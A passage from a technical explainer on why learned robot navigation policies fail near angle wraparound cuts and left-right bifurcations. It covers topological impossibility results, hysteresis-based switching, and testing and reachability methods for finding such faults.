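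A jump can also come from both wraparound and a real choice between left and right. At (-5, 0) the headings are 76° apart under any encoding. But when they are stored in [0, 2π), their numbers differ by 4.95 radians, or 284°, so the network crosses between them the long way round. At (-1.5, 0) the interval [-π, π) causes the same problem. A plain difference of more than π between two stored headings always means wraparound, even if the unit vectors also show a bifurcation.

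### One start, three encodings

The following run starts at (-5, 0), straight in front of the obstacle. It was calculated from the steering field, not measured on a trained network. The calculation assumes that on the x-axis the policy outputs the midpoint of the labels just above and just below the axis, and that the robot moves at the labelled speed, which is the same on both sides. For the cosine-sine encoding, the policy outputs the midpoint of the two cosine-sine pairs, and atan2 converts it back into a heading. The robot stays on the x-axis throughout, so the table gives only x.

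| Step | [-π, π) | Cosine-sine | [0, 2π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -5.00 | -5.00 | -5.00 |
| 1 | -4.24 | -4.24 | -5.76 |
| 2 | -3.51 | -3.51 | -6.54, outside the training square |
| 3 | -2.86 | -2.86 | |
| 4 | -2.31 | -2.31 | |
| 5 | -1.87 | -1.87 | |
| 6 | -1.48 | -2.25 | |
| 7 | -0.99, collision | -1.82 | |
| 8 | | -2.21 | |

With headings stored in [-π, π), the two numbers are always θ and -θ. Their midpoint is 0, so the robot drives right at every step and enters the avoid set on the seventh. Rober and colleagues predicted that this interval would make the approach side unsafe, and the calculation gives the same result for a robot on the axis.

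The cosine-sine robot makes the same first five moves. At x = -5, the midpoint of (0.79, 0.62) and (0.79, -0.62) is (0.79, 0), which also points due right. At this stage, the robot drives straight at the obstacle because it averages left and right, not because of wraparound.

The two runs separate once the robot passes x = -2, where the field starts to point backwards, away from the obstacle. At x = -1.87 the headings are 101° and -101°. The midpoint of their unit vectors points left, but the midpoint of their numbers is still 0. Wraparound causes only the last two moves of the first run, which end in the collision. The cosine-sine robot instead turns back and moves back and forth around x = -2, eventually between about -2.11 and -1.70.

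When the heading is stored in [0, 2π), the midpoint is π everywhere on the axis, so the robot backs away. It avoids the obstacle but doesn't get past it.

A policy that outputs velocity components slows down instead of shuttling. From (-5, 0) it reaches x = -2.23 after seven steps, and each further step roughly halves the remaining distance to x = -2. Rober and colleagues certified that their linear robot, which has this kind of output, is safe when it starts in a box centred on (-5, 0). The certificate guarantees only that the robot stays out of the avoid set, so the robot can stall without violating it.

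So removing the cut prevents the wrong-way command, but a robot can still stall. Stalls may be rare, because the field pushes robots away from the axis and a small offset grows quickly. If the linear robot's output changed steadily across a band 0.1 wide at x = -2, each step would multiply the robot's distance from the axis by about nine, and the robot would soon leave on one side.

Hand-designed controllers that don't involve angles can stall in the same way. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) compares three controllers in simulation. From one starting position, the smooth controller without switching stopped at an unwanted equilibrium, while the two that could switch between modes reached the destination. Such equilibria often attract only a vanishingly small set of starting points, but according to *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems*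 (2025), arbitrarily small noise or disturbances can enlarge that set.

### Why no continuous policy can serve every start

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in some tasks every continuous policy must fail from at least one start. In plain words, if robots may start anywhere on a loop around an obstacle, no continuous policy can bring all of them to an ordinary goal region by a fixed time without a collision. The theorem lists six conditions that cannot all hold at once:

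1. The policy is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its slope never exceeds some fixed limit.
2. The robot's motion depends on state and command in the same well-behaved way.
3. No robot enters the forbidden region at any time up to T.
4. Every robot is in the goal region at time T.
5. Any loop inside the goal region can shrink to a point without touching the obstacle.
6. The set of starting states contains a loop that cannot.

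The proof imagines one robot at every point of a loop around the obstacle, all running the same policy. By conditions 1 and 2, their positions still form a closed loop at every later moment. If no robot collides, the loop moves and stretches without crossing the obstacle, and at time T it lies entirely inside the goal region, where it can shrink to a point. The original loop could therefore shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. This is impossible, just as you can't take a rubber band off an infinitely tall post without cutting it.

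Zou and colleagues present the result as a proof that continuous policies violate safety constraints. But a policy can also fail by breaking condition 4, which requires the robot to arrive in time. The robot that stalls at x = -2 fails this way.

The sixth condition also matters, because if every robot starts on the left of the obstacle, a continuous policy can be safe by always passing above it, though robots that start low then make a long detour. For this case, Zou and colleagues prove a weaker theorem that no continuous policy can reproduce the best paths if they go round both sides. A designer can therefore sometimes avoid a bifurcation by fixing a side in advance, as traffic rules do, and accepting the longer route.

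Farber's *Instabilities of Robot Motion* treats the same obstruction for mechanical systems in general. It defines a motion planner as a rule that takes a start and a destination and returns a complete path between them. Farber proves that a continuous rule exists if and only if the set of all admissible positions is contractible, meaning that the set can shrink to a single point within itself.

His example is a robot on an island. If the island is convex, the robot can always take the straight line, and that rule is continuous. If the island has a lake in the middle, no rule can be continuous everywhere. Suppose the start stays fixed while the destination moves once around the lake. A path that changes continuously with the destination ends up with an extra turn around the lake. But the destination is back where it began, so the rule must return the original path.

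A planner for such an island has to switch between at least two continuous rules. On a circular track around the lake, two are enough. The planner takes the shorter way, and goes counter-clockwise if both ways are equally long. Farber also defines a planner's order of instability, the largest number of rules that arbitrarily small changes in the input can select between. He proves that for smooth spaces the lowest order of instability any planner can have equals the minimum number of rules, so adding more rules cannot remove the choice between left and right.

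A continuous safe controller can be impossible even without an obstacle. In *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, de Sa and Ames (2026) consider a point that drifts outwards from the centre of a disc of radius 1, with a velocity equal to its position plus a command of length 1. The controller must keep the point in the disc. Some command works at every position, but they prove that no continuous controller works for the whole disc. On the edge, the only safe command points at the centre, so the command has winding number 1 there. A continuous command would then have to be zero somewhere inside the disc, which is impossible because its length is always 1. Writing the command as a cosine and a sine does not help.

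### Vehicles that keep moving

The leftover fault can be a stall or a crash, depending largely on whether the vehicle can stop or turn back. Zou and colleagues tested vehicles that were supposed to keep moving, and these crashed.

They trained their policies by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards for the actions it tries instead of copying examples. In the first simulated task, a car had to steer around a stationary obstacle on its path and then return to the path. Two standard algorithms, SAC and DSAC, produced continuous policies that steered left when the car was on the left of the road and right when it was on the right. Near the centre, these policies steered almost straight ahead.

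The team then started the car at lateral positions of +0.01, 0 and -0.01 metres. The DSAC policy's steering changed smoothly across these starts, although no safe path lies between the left and right detours, and it violated the safety constraint. Random starts had not revealed this because the dangerous range was under a centimetre wide. The collision came from combining a continuous policy with training that favoured both sides. It was not strictly inevitable, since all these cars started on the same side of the obstacle and a policy that always passed on the left could have been safe.

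In the second task, another vehicle approached from the side. The car should accelerate if it is far enough ahead and brake if it is behind, but the continuous policies again output a command in between. The commands in this task are not headings, so changing the angle encoding could not have helped.

In a physical test, a Geekplus M200 mobile robot followed a straight line at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. Under the continuous policy, it avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but collided when it started from a central position.

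Their remedy, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), has the network output several candidate commands and a probability for each. The robot carries out the most probable candidate, so its command can jump when a different candidate becomes the most probable. During training, a limit on the network's slope discourages it from approximating the jump with a steep ramp in any one candidate. In the tests, the MUPO policy passed the obstacle from all three simulated starts, and the physical robot avoided it from the centre as well.

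### Noise at the dividing line

A controller that can jump between steering left and steering right may still fail to commit to either. A robot near the dividing line may be on the left but measure its position as on the right. It then steers right, crosses the line, mismeasures its position again and steers left.

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, showed this with a simulated vehicle that moves forward at a fixed speed and chooses its sideways speed from five values. They trained it with Deep Q-Network (DQN), a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the best one. Such a policy can switch abruptly. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the measured sideways position, the vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but it crashed when it started on the line. MUPO's choice of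 the most probable candidate has no memory either, so the same kind of noise could in principle make it hesitate too.

In their other example, the bifurcation occurs without a cut in the policy's input or output. A point moves on the unit circle and must reach (1, 0). The policy observes the coordinates (x, y), which are the cosine and sine of the point's angle, and outputs a turning speed between -1 and 1. The reward, -|atan2(y, x)|/π, is also continuous, because the absolute value approaches π from both sides of the negative x-axis.

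The team trained this policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for continuous commands. The policy learned to turn clockwise on the upper half of the circle and counter-clockwise on the lower half. With noise of magnitude 0.1, the point reached the target when it started on either half. When it started at (-1, 0), directly opposite the target, it was still stuck near that position after four seconds.

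A robot that turns on the spot to face a goal has the same problem. Its turning speed must have opposite signs on either side of the target direction. If the speed varies continuously with heading, it must also be zero at some other heading, where the robot stops turning. A controller based on the wrapped difference doesn't stop, because its command jumps at the heading opposite the target, but noise at that jump can make the robot switch back and forth between turning left and right.

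The size of a control step also matters. At (-2, 0), following its labels would move the ground robot about 0.39 units sideways in one step. Noise of 0.1 could not then make it mistake which side it is on, so it would probably escape. A robot that corrects its course many times a second moves much less between measurements, so it is easier to trap.

### The hysteresis remedy

De Priester and colleagues solve this by making the robot remember its choice. Hysteresis means that a system switches at different points depending on which way it is going, like a thermostat that turns on at 19°C and off at 21°C. Their method has seven steps, which they illustrate on the unit circle:

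1. Train an ordinary policy on the whole circle.
2. Find the critical points, from which neighbouring starts go opposite ways. Here there is one, at angle π.
3. Split the circle there into two halves, from 0 to π and from π to 2π.
4. Treat the trained policy as two policies, one for each half. The first turns clockwise and the second counter-clockwise.
5. Run each policy backwards in time from the critical point for 0.5 seconds, and add the states it reaches to its half. The first set now covers 0 to 1.13π and the second 0.87π to 2π.
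6. Train a separate policy on each enlarged set, starting from the network of step 1.
7. Add a variable q, equal to 0 or 1, that records which policy is active. Change q only when the measured state leaves the active policy's set.

Suppose the point is at π and q is 0. The first policy turns it clockwise, towards smaller angles. A noisy measurement may put it at 1.03π, on the other half of the circle, but this is still inside the first set, so q doesn't change and the point keeps turning clockwise. Only a measurement beyond 1.13π would change q, and then only one below 0.87π would change it back.

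The overlap must be wider than the noise. On the circle, the overlap is 0.26π, about 0.82 radians, and the noise is 0.1. In simulation, the new controller reached the target from all five starting positions tested, including π, where the PPO policy got stuck under the same noise. From 0.9π and 1.1π, the direction depended on the initial value of q, as it should in the overlap. The method also steered the vehicle past the obstacle from the starting position where DQN had crashed.

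Each new network is continuous and has no jump to learn. The topological argument does not apply to the whole controller because its state now includes q, which cannot change gradually from 0 to 1.

Hysteresis could also help the ground robot with wraparound, although nobody has tried it. One network would always pass above the obstacle and the other always below. Neither would handle headings all the way around the obstacle, so an engineer could store both networks' headings between -π and π if the overlaps were narrow enough to keep the headings away from due left.

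Later studies support using memory. *SAC-MoE* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle whose dynamics differ between parts of its workspace. A controller that switched between two specialist policies did worse than one of the specialists alone. In the worst case, it became trapped at a boundary, oscillating between the two policies, even though it always had correct information about which dynamics applied. In *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026), removing hysteresis from a robot's learned controller increased the number of heading reversals.

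The original group has also extended the method. *MultiHyRL* (De Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) applies it to obstacle avoidance when an attacker corrupts the observations. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (De Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) adds a timer that enforces a minimum time between switches, which prevents rapid switching under bounded noise.

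### Policies that sample their commands

A policy that turns random noise into a command can sometimes go left and sometimes right from the same state. As in the work of Datres and colleagues, either the output changes sharply with the noise or some commands fall between left and right. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, calculate what share of the commands must be invalid when a forbidden gap separates the safe groups, such as the routes left and right around a kitchen island.

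Their lower bound depends on W/L, where 2W is the minimum distance between the groups and L is the largest rate at which the command changes with the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and the policy uses two groups equally often, the bound implies that at least 2Φ(W/L) - 1 of the commands are invalid, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That is 8% when W/L = 0.1 and 0.8% when W/L = 0.01. The guaranteed share is smaller if the policy favours one group, and zero if it uses only one. To avoid invalid commands, Soh and Lim suggest making a discrete choice of group before the network generates the command.

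An angle encoding can create such groups where none exist. At (1.5, 0), behind the obstacle, the headings that avoid a collision in the next step form one unbroken arc, from 120° below due right to 120° above it. Stored in [0, 2π), they become two intervals, 0 to 2.09 and 4.19 to 6.28 radians. A sampling policy that outputs this number and uses both intervals must sometimes command a heading in the gap between them, which leads into the obstacle. With the cosine-sine encoding, the safe headings stay connected, so the policy does not have to cross the gap.

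Good benchmark scores do not show that sampling policies have solved the choice between left and right. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compares popular sampling policies on common imitation tasks and finds that their advantage comes from computing the command in several supervised steps with some added randomness, not from representing several kinds of behaviour. A simple two-step policy trained by regression did about as well.

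A safety filter outside the policy can also handle the policy's competing commands. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, use the policy's whole mixture of candidate commands to search for a trajectory that is likely under the policy and satisfies the safety constraints. Averaging two parking manoeuvres can be as bad as averaging left and right. In the paper's autonomous parking tests, the vehicle reached the goal more often overall with this filter than with one that considered only the most likely candidate or one that filtered each candidate separately.

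## Why training error and random tests miss the fault, and how sampling can find it

A policy with the wraparound fault can have a low training error and pass thousands of random tests, because the headings at which it fails make up such a small part of the state space. The ground robot is simple enough that we can calculate this fraction.

The following figures are calculated, not measured on the trained network. They assume that the training points cover the 12 by 12 square uniformly, although Rober and colleagues sampled more densely near the obstacle. They also assume that the network makes no errors outside the transition band behind the obstacle, and that the heading changes linearly across the band, which is 0.01 wide and centred on the x-axis. The width is a guess, because Rober and colleagues did not report one. The linear change is a simplification, because a ReLU network's output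 is piecewise linear and may bend within the band.

### What the band adds to the training error

The band runs along the positive x-axis from the origin to the edge of the square. It is 6 units long and has an area of 0.06, which is 0.042% of the square. On the axis the network outputs π where the correct heading is close to 0 or 2π, so the error there is about π. It falls in a straight line to zero at each edge of the band. The mean square of such an error is π²/3, or 3.29. Averaged over the whole square, this adds

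3.29 × 0.06/144 ≈ 0.0014 rad²

to the mean squared error. The square root is 0.037 radians, or about 2°. A policy whose headings were all wrong by 2° would have the same training error, and it would steer perfectly well.

Sorting the errors is more informative than averaging them. Of 100,000 uniformly drawn test points, about 42 would lie in the band. The 99.9th percentile of the error would still be zero, but the 99.99th would be about 137°. Looking at the ten largest errors and where they occur is a quick first check.

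The band adds to the loss in proportion to its width, so training can lower the loss by narrowing the band, which makes the fault harder to find.

### How often a random start leads to a collision

Suppose a tester starts the robot at random positions in the square and simulates one step. Behind the obstacle, only starts in the band between about x = 1 and x = 2 can end in the avoid set. The share of the band's width that leads to a collision is about half at x = 1, a third at x = 1.5 and zero at x = 2, averaging 0.33. The colliding states therefore have an area of 0.0033, or 2.3 parts in 100,000 of the square's area.

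Ten thousand random starts would produce 0.23 collisions on average, and about 80% of such tests would produce none. A tester would need about 130,000 starts for a 95% chance of at least one collision. Rober and colleagues used 50,000 uniform samples to approximate the backprojection sets of a different target. Here, that many samples would put about one state in the collision region.

Simulating more steps from each start hardly helps. A robot that starts between x = 2 and x = 3 can collide on its second step, but only if its first step lands it in the dangerous part of the band. Its height after one step is y' = y + v sin θ(y), so a small difference in starting height grows by the factor

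dy'/dy = 1 + v cos θ · dθ/dy

Across the band, θ falls by about 6.1 radians as y rises by 0.01, so dθ/dy is about -610. Where the robot drives left, cos θ is close to -1 and the speed is close to 1, so one step multiplies small differences in height by about 600. The dangerous part of the band is about 0.003 high, so the starting heights that lead into it span about 0.000005. The two-step collision region is therefore about 600 times thinner than the one-step region, and it takes about 80 million starts to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

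All of this depends on the assumed width, as a band 0.5 wide shows.

| | Band 0.01 wide | Band 0.5 wide |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to the mean squared error | 0.0014 rad² | 0.07 rad² |
| Root mean square error | 2° | 15° |
| Starts that collide in one step | 2.3 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected collisions in 10,000 starts | 0.23 | about 10 |
| Starts for a 95% chance of a collision | 130,000 | about 3,000 |
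| Growth of a height difference per step | about 600 times | about 13 times |

With the wide band, the training error would look suspicious and 10,000 random starts would almost certainly reveal the fault. But a tester doesn't know the band's width in advance, and it can be small in practice. In Zou and colleagues' driving task, for example, the dangerous range was less than a centimetre wide.

These starts also cover the whole square. Tests from the robot's normal starting box alone would never find the fault.

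### Comparing neighbouring states

Two points on opposite sides of the band are much easier to find than one point inside it. A test can pick a random state and a second state 0.1 away in a random direction, evaluate the policy at both, and flag the pair if the commanded headings differ by more than, say, one radian. About 26 in 10,000 such pairs straddle the positive x-axis. Testing about 1,100 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one, which requires about 2,200 evaluations of the network and no simulation.

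The comparison must use the stored numbers. A tester who compares wrapped differences, which is right for almost every other purpose, will find a difference of only 13° at (1.5, 0) and miss the fault.

The distance between the points matters too. In a band 0.5 wide, the headings at two points 0.1 apart differ by at most 1.2 radians, and most pairs would fall below the threshold. Comparing points one unit apart would detect the wide band but also flag places where the correct heading changes quickly, so it makes sense to run the search at several distances. Short bands are still easy to miss, for example where most of the jump lies inside a wall.

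The same search works on the training data before anyone trains a network, because the jump is already in the examples.

### Bisecting to the band

Once the search has flagged a pair, bisection finds the band between the two points. Each step evaluates the policy at the midpoint. If the output is below π, the midpoint replaces the end with the lower output; otherwise, it replaces the end with the higher output. A continuous policy must output π somewhere between the two ends at every stage. Twenty steps, with one evaluation each, reduce a gap of 0.1 to about one ten-millionth.

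Bisection also measures the band. While both points are outside the band, the difference between their outputs divided by the distance between them doubles with each halving. Once both points are inside, this quotient levels off at the slope of the ramp, here about 610. If it keeps doubling until the points are as close as the computer's precision allows, the policy probably has a true jump, for example because it selects from a list, and there may be no wrong headings in between.

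Testers more often bisect on outcomes. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) does this with a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180° and drives on forwards. The test conditions form a grid of 1,152, varying factors such as the weather and the speed at which the spin begins. The search starts at the corners of the grid. Wherever one tested condition passes and another on the same line fails, it tests the condition halfway between them. It then tests the middle of the grid and the neighbours of every condition that passed.

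The search used 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 passing conditions. It missed two sparse groups of passes because every condition it sampled there failed. The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11% under training conditions, but it passed only 16.9% of the trials in the full grid.

Outcome bisection would miss the ground robot's fault for a similar reason. At x = 1.5, a robot just above the axis drives away safely, and so does a robot just below it. Since both tests pass, the search would not test any points between them. The two robots' commands do disagree, so the bisection has to compare commands to find the fault.

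### Classifying the jump and driving from inside it

The pair search will also flag the negative x-axis, where the robot really has to choose a side. Comparing the unit vectors of the two headings, as described earlier, distinguishes wraparound from such a choice and takes very little computation.

A jump is dangerous only if the headings between its two ends steer the robot into the avoid set, and a tester has to run simulations to find out whether they do. Bisection can find the position where the controller commands any intermediate heading, not just π. A tester might use it to choose 100 starting positions at x = 1.5, with commanded headings spread evenly from 0.11 to 6.17, and simulate one step from each. By the calculation above, about a third of these runs would end in the avoid set.

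Starts further back have to be set more precisely, because a tiny error in the starting height puts the robot outside the band for its second step. To find longer routes to a collision, the tester has to bisect again, this time on where the first step lands. A few runs in which the robot drives away don't show that the band is harmless.

### Sweeping through a full circle

A sweep tests positions all the way around the obstacle instead of random pairs. On a circle of radius 1.5, which just clears the corners of the avoid set, 360 evenly spaced positions are 0.026 units apart. The band crosses the circle, so one pair of neighbours must straddle it or have a point inside it. If the positions are at 0.5°, 1.5° and so on up to 359.5°, the pair on either side of the x-axis has commands of about 0.12 and 6.17.

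The sweep must compare the last position with the first. A loop that compares each position with the next one in the list makes 359 comparisons and leaves out the one between 359.5° and 0.5°, where the fault is.

If a policy takes the robot's heading as an input, a tester can sweep the heading instead. The most useful comparison is between stored headings of -π + 0.001 and π - 0.001, with all other inputs the same. These headings are only 0.002 radians apart, so the two commands should be almost equal.

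Each sweep covers one circle with every other input held fixed. For a policy that also observes speed or moving obstacles, a tester would have to repeat the sweep for many values of those inputs, and could still miss a fault that appears only in certain combinations.

### Rotating the whole scene

Some tasks have no preferred direction. If the robot, the obstacles and the goal all turn by an angle α, the correct heading turns by α as well. A tester can use this to test the controller without knowing the correct heading, because wrap(g(rotated scene) - g(original scene) - α) should be zero for every α.

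Rotating a scene through a full circle moves the correct command across the cut, so every scene tested gives a chance to find the band. One-degree steps may still skip a narrow band, with correct commands on both sides. The tester should therefore also look for jumps in the stored number from one step to the next, and bisect the rotation angle between the two steps where a jump occurs.

The test doesn't apply to the ground robot, which has to travel from left to right. Its steering field has only a mirror symmetry, so reflecting a position in the x-axis should change a heading of θ to 2π - θ. A mirror test would miss the fault if the ramp is centred on the axis. The outputs at heights y and -y would then always add up to 2π, even inside the band, because driving left along the axis satisfies the symmetry as well as driving right does.

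### RoCUS: sampling situations that produce a chosen behaviour

Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling (*RoCUS*; Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) finds typical situations in which a controller behaves in a specified way. It starts with a probability distribution over tasks, such as random arrangements of obstacles, and a function b that assigns a number to each run. The number might be the path's deviation from a straight line or its average distance from obstacles. The method then draws tasks that are likely under that distribution and give a value of b close to a target b*.

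Few tasks match the target exactly, so RoCUS scores each task by its probability multiplied by a bell curve centred on b*. It draws samples with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is a small random change to the one before:

1. Start with a random task, simulate the controller on it and compute its score.
2. Change the task slightly, for example by moving the obstacles, and simulate again.
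3. If the new score is higher, move to the new task. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. (This is the rule for symmetric changes. Otherwise a correction factor applies.)
4. Record the current task, whether or not it changed, and go back to step 2.

The user sets the width of the bell curve by choosing what share of ordinary runs should count as close to the target. A second mode searches for extreme values of b instead of a fixed target. Each sampling run in the paper collected 10,000 samples, discarded the first 5,000 and took about one to three hours on a consumer computer. Keeping the most extreme of many random runs gave less varied examples, and the variety depended on the number of random runs.

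The team tested a neural network that had learned to steer a point robot diagonally across a square arena. Sampling for nearly straight paths showed that the robot mostly passed obstacles on the left, although nothing in the task favoured that side. It also drove very close to obstacles, because a smoothing step had pulled the example paths tight around them.

This network's output was one of 100 heading bins between 0 and 2π, so it could not have had a wraparound band. The team used bins to avoid averaging left and right.

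Nobody has tested RoCUS on wraparound, but it could search for the ground robot's fault. Its success would depend heavily on the choice of b. If b is the distance the robot moves to the left, its value is about the same everywhere behind the obstacle except in the band, so nothing guides the sampler to the band and it has to land there by luck. A better choice is the difference between the stored commands at two points, one 0.1 above the state and one 0.1 below it. This difference is large throughout a strip 0.2 high, which is much easier to find.

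### Falsification

Falsification means searching for one starting state from which the system breaks its specification. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that the search does not have to be exhaustive, so falsification scales better than formal proof and requires fewer assumptions about the network.

Many such methods look for low rewards. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) argue in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this works poorly for well-trained policies, whose rewards are high almost everywhere. Their method, Prior Random Testing, ignores rewards and spreads tests evenly over the possible starts, beginning where the tester expects the task to be hardest. To create a test, it finds the input with the widest gap between earlier values and usually picks a value near the middle of that gap or at the end of the range.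 It then keeps only the earlier tests close to this value and repeats the procedure for the next input.

Lin and colleagues compared it with random testing and several other methods on four simulated control tasks. One of these, MDPFuzz, mutates earlier tests and is guided mainly by rewards. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Failures per 100,000 random tests | Random testing | Prior Random Testing | MDPFuzz |
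|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Walking with a humanoid robot | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

In the pole task, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate where the failures are, and MDPFuzz did far worse than random testing. On the hill, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz did best. The ground robot is more like the pole task, because a reward for staying away from the obstacle would be just as high right beside the band as elsewhere nearby.

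In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) rank MDPFuzz first among five such methods, but also find random testing competitive on simple tasks. Their results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' because the policies they tested failed far more often, in 1.1% to 7.2% of random tests, and because finding many failures is a different goal from finding the first one.

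The ground robot's failures, at 2.3 per 100,000, are at least 24 times rarer than any in the table. Lin and colleagues found failures in compact blocks and scattered points, but the wraparound collisions fill a thin strip, about one unit long and 0.003 high, that evenly spread tests can easily miss.

But the code specifies where the cut is, so the tester can sample states whose correct heading is close to it instead of guessing which states are difficult. If the tester draws starts only from x between 1 and 2 and y between -0.05 and 0.05, about 3.3% of them collide in one step, and about 90 starts give a 95% chance of at least one collision.

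Sampling can also search for observation errors that make a planner fail. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added noise to the position at which a self-driving truck perceived a nearby vehicle. The truck used a commercial planner, not a learned policy. Ordinary random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a second policy to choose the noise, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. However, its failures tended to follow a single pattern and required noise that was much less probable than the noise behind the failures from a diffusion-based sampler, which caused collisions in only 3.1% of its runs. A search of this kind could show whether plausible disturbances would push the ground robot from its normal route into the band.

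### From concentrated samples to a probability

The 3.3% collision rate applies only to the narrow box, but importance sampling can convert it into a rate for the whole square. It weights each sample by how likely the state is under the original distribution, divided by how likely it is under the distribution actually used. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) combine samples from a suspected failure region with samples from everywhere, so that no weight can become too large.

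Suppose half of 10,000 starts come from the narrow box and half from the whole square. About 165 of them collide, and each collision in the box has a weight of about 0.0014. The estimate is 165 × 0.0014/10,000, or again 2.3 in 100,000. Plain random sampling with 10,000 starts would most likely have found no collisions.

A guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate is harder to get than a good estimate. At 95% confidence, Dietrich and colleagues' formula puts the limit for this example at about 170 in 100,000, because the samples may have missed failures outside the box. In their test of one car following another, their limit approached the true value faster than the standard method's did as the number of samples grew.

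### What a search can prove

A collision found by any of these methods proves that the system has a fault, and anyone can repeat the run to check. The tester should confirm that a better policy could have avoided the collision, as Kang and colleagues do by counting a failure only if a separately trained policy succeeds from the same start. The simulator can also be wrong. Chandra Shekar and colleagues found that theirs generated sideways accelerations that no tyre could produce. With wraparound, the wrong heading comes from the network, so that error doesn't depend on the simulator's physics.

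A search that finds nothing proves much less. If N independent random tests produce no failures, the standard binomial bound limits the failure probability to about 3/N at 95% confidence. For 10,000 clean tests of the ground robot, the limit is 30 in 100,000, about 13 times the actual share of starts that lead to a collision, so the robot can pass every test and still have the fault.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. A search finds only what its pass criterion counts as a failure. In Chandra Shekar and colleagues' study, the test software gave its highest rating to a setting in which no car completed the turn before the controller handed back control.

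More samples lower the limit but never bring it to zero. To rule out a collision from every state in a region, a method also has to account for the states between the samples.

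## Finding the fault with backward reachability

Reachability analysis computes with whole sets of states instead of single runs, so it covers even a transition band thin enough to fall between samples. Rober and colleagues applied backward reachability analysis to the ground robot and found the wraparound fault by examining the rectangles it produced.

### Forward, backreachable and backprojection sets

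Let f(x) = p(x, g(x)) be one step of the closed loop, where g is the policy and p is the robot's motion. The forward reachable set contains every state in which the robot can be after t steps if it starts somewhere in a region X₀:

F_t(X₀) = {fᵗ(x) : x in X₀}

Here fᵗ means f applied t times.

Backward analysis begins with a target X_T, such as the avoid set, and works back in time. The backreachable set contains the states from which some allowed command leads into the target in one step:

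B₁(X_T) = {x in X : p(x, u) is in X_T for some u in U}

U is the set of allowed commands, and X is the operating region, which has to include every state the robot could come from. The backprojection set contains the states from which the policy's own command leads into the target:

P₁(X_T) = {x in X : p(x, g(x)) is in X_T}

The policy always issues an allowed command, so the backprojection set always lies inside the backreachable set. For example, the point (2, 0), one unit behind the obstacle, is in the backreachable set because a robot there could drive left at full speed. It is in the backprojection set only if the policy commands that motion.

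*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) defines P_t as the set of states that reach the target in exactly t steps, so a safety check needs all the sets from P₁ up to the last step of interest. Several later papers use "backward reachable set" for what is called the backprojection set here.

### Why a safety check needs sets that are too large

Computing these sets exactly is rarely practical for a robot controlled by a neural network, so the tools compute approximations. A safety check needs an over-approximation, which contains every state in the true set and possibly some harmless ones. If the approximation missed a dangerous state, the robot could start there and crash even though the check passed. An under-approximation contains only states from the true set, though possibly not all of them, so it can be used to prove that a robot starting in one of those states will reach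 the target.

| Computed set | Compared with the starting region | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation, target = avoid set | No overlap | No start leads to a collision |
| Over-approximation, target = avoid set | Overlap | Nothing yet, because the shared states may be harmless |
| Under-approximation, target = avoid set | Overlap | Some starts lead to a collision |
| Under-approximation, target = goal | Covers the whole region | Every start reaches the goal |

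### Where forward analysis fails

A forward check computes where the robot can go and tests whether that region overlaps the obstacle. This works if all the robots pass on the same side. Suppose instead that two robots start at (-5, 0.5) and (-5, -0.5) and follow the steering field exactly. After seven steps they are at about (-0.49, 4.55) and (-0.49, -4.55), each more than three units from the avoid set. But any convex set that contains both robots also contains the straight line between them, which runs through the obstacle.

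Rober and colleagues show this with the linear version of their robot and a starting box centred on (-5, 0). The forward tool represents each reachable set as a single convex shape. That shape has to span both branches, so the tool reports a possible collision and can't certify the policy. The backward analysis certified the policy in 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward analysis.

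Splitting the starting box into smaller pieces doesn't easily help because, as Rober and colleagues point out, the split would have to follow exactly the line where the learned policy changes sides. Any piece that straddles this line has the same problem, since a continuous policy keeps a connected piece connected. If the policy is safe, the piece stretches into a thin strand that passes to the left of the obstacle, near (-2, 0), where robots can stall. A convex set cannot bend around the obstacle to follow this strand.

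### BReach-MILP, one step back

For the nonlinear robot, Rober and colleagues used the BReach-MILP algorithm. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can find the true optimum of such a problem, or at least a guaranteed bound on it, which is why the resulting sets can be trusted. The difficult part is expressing the robot's behaviour as a MILP.

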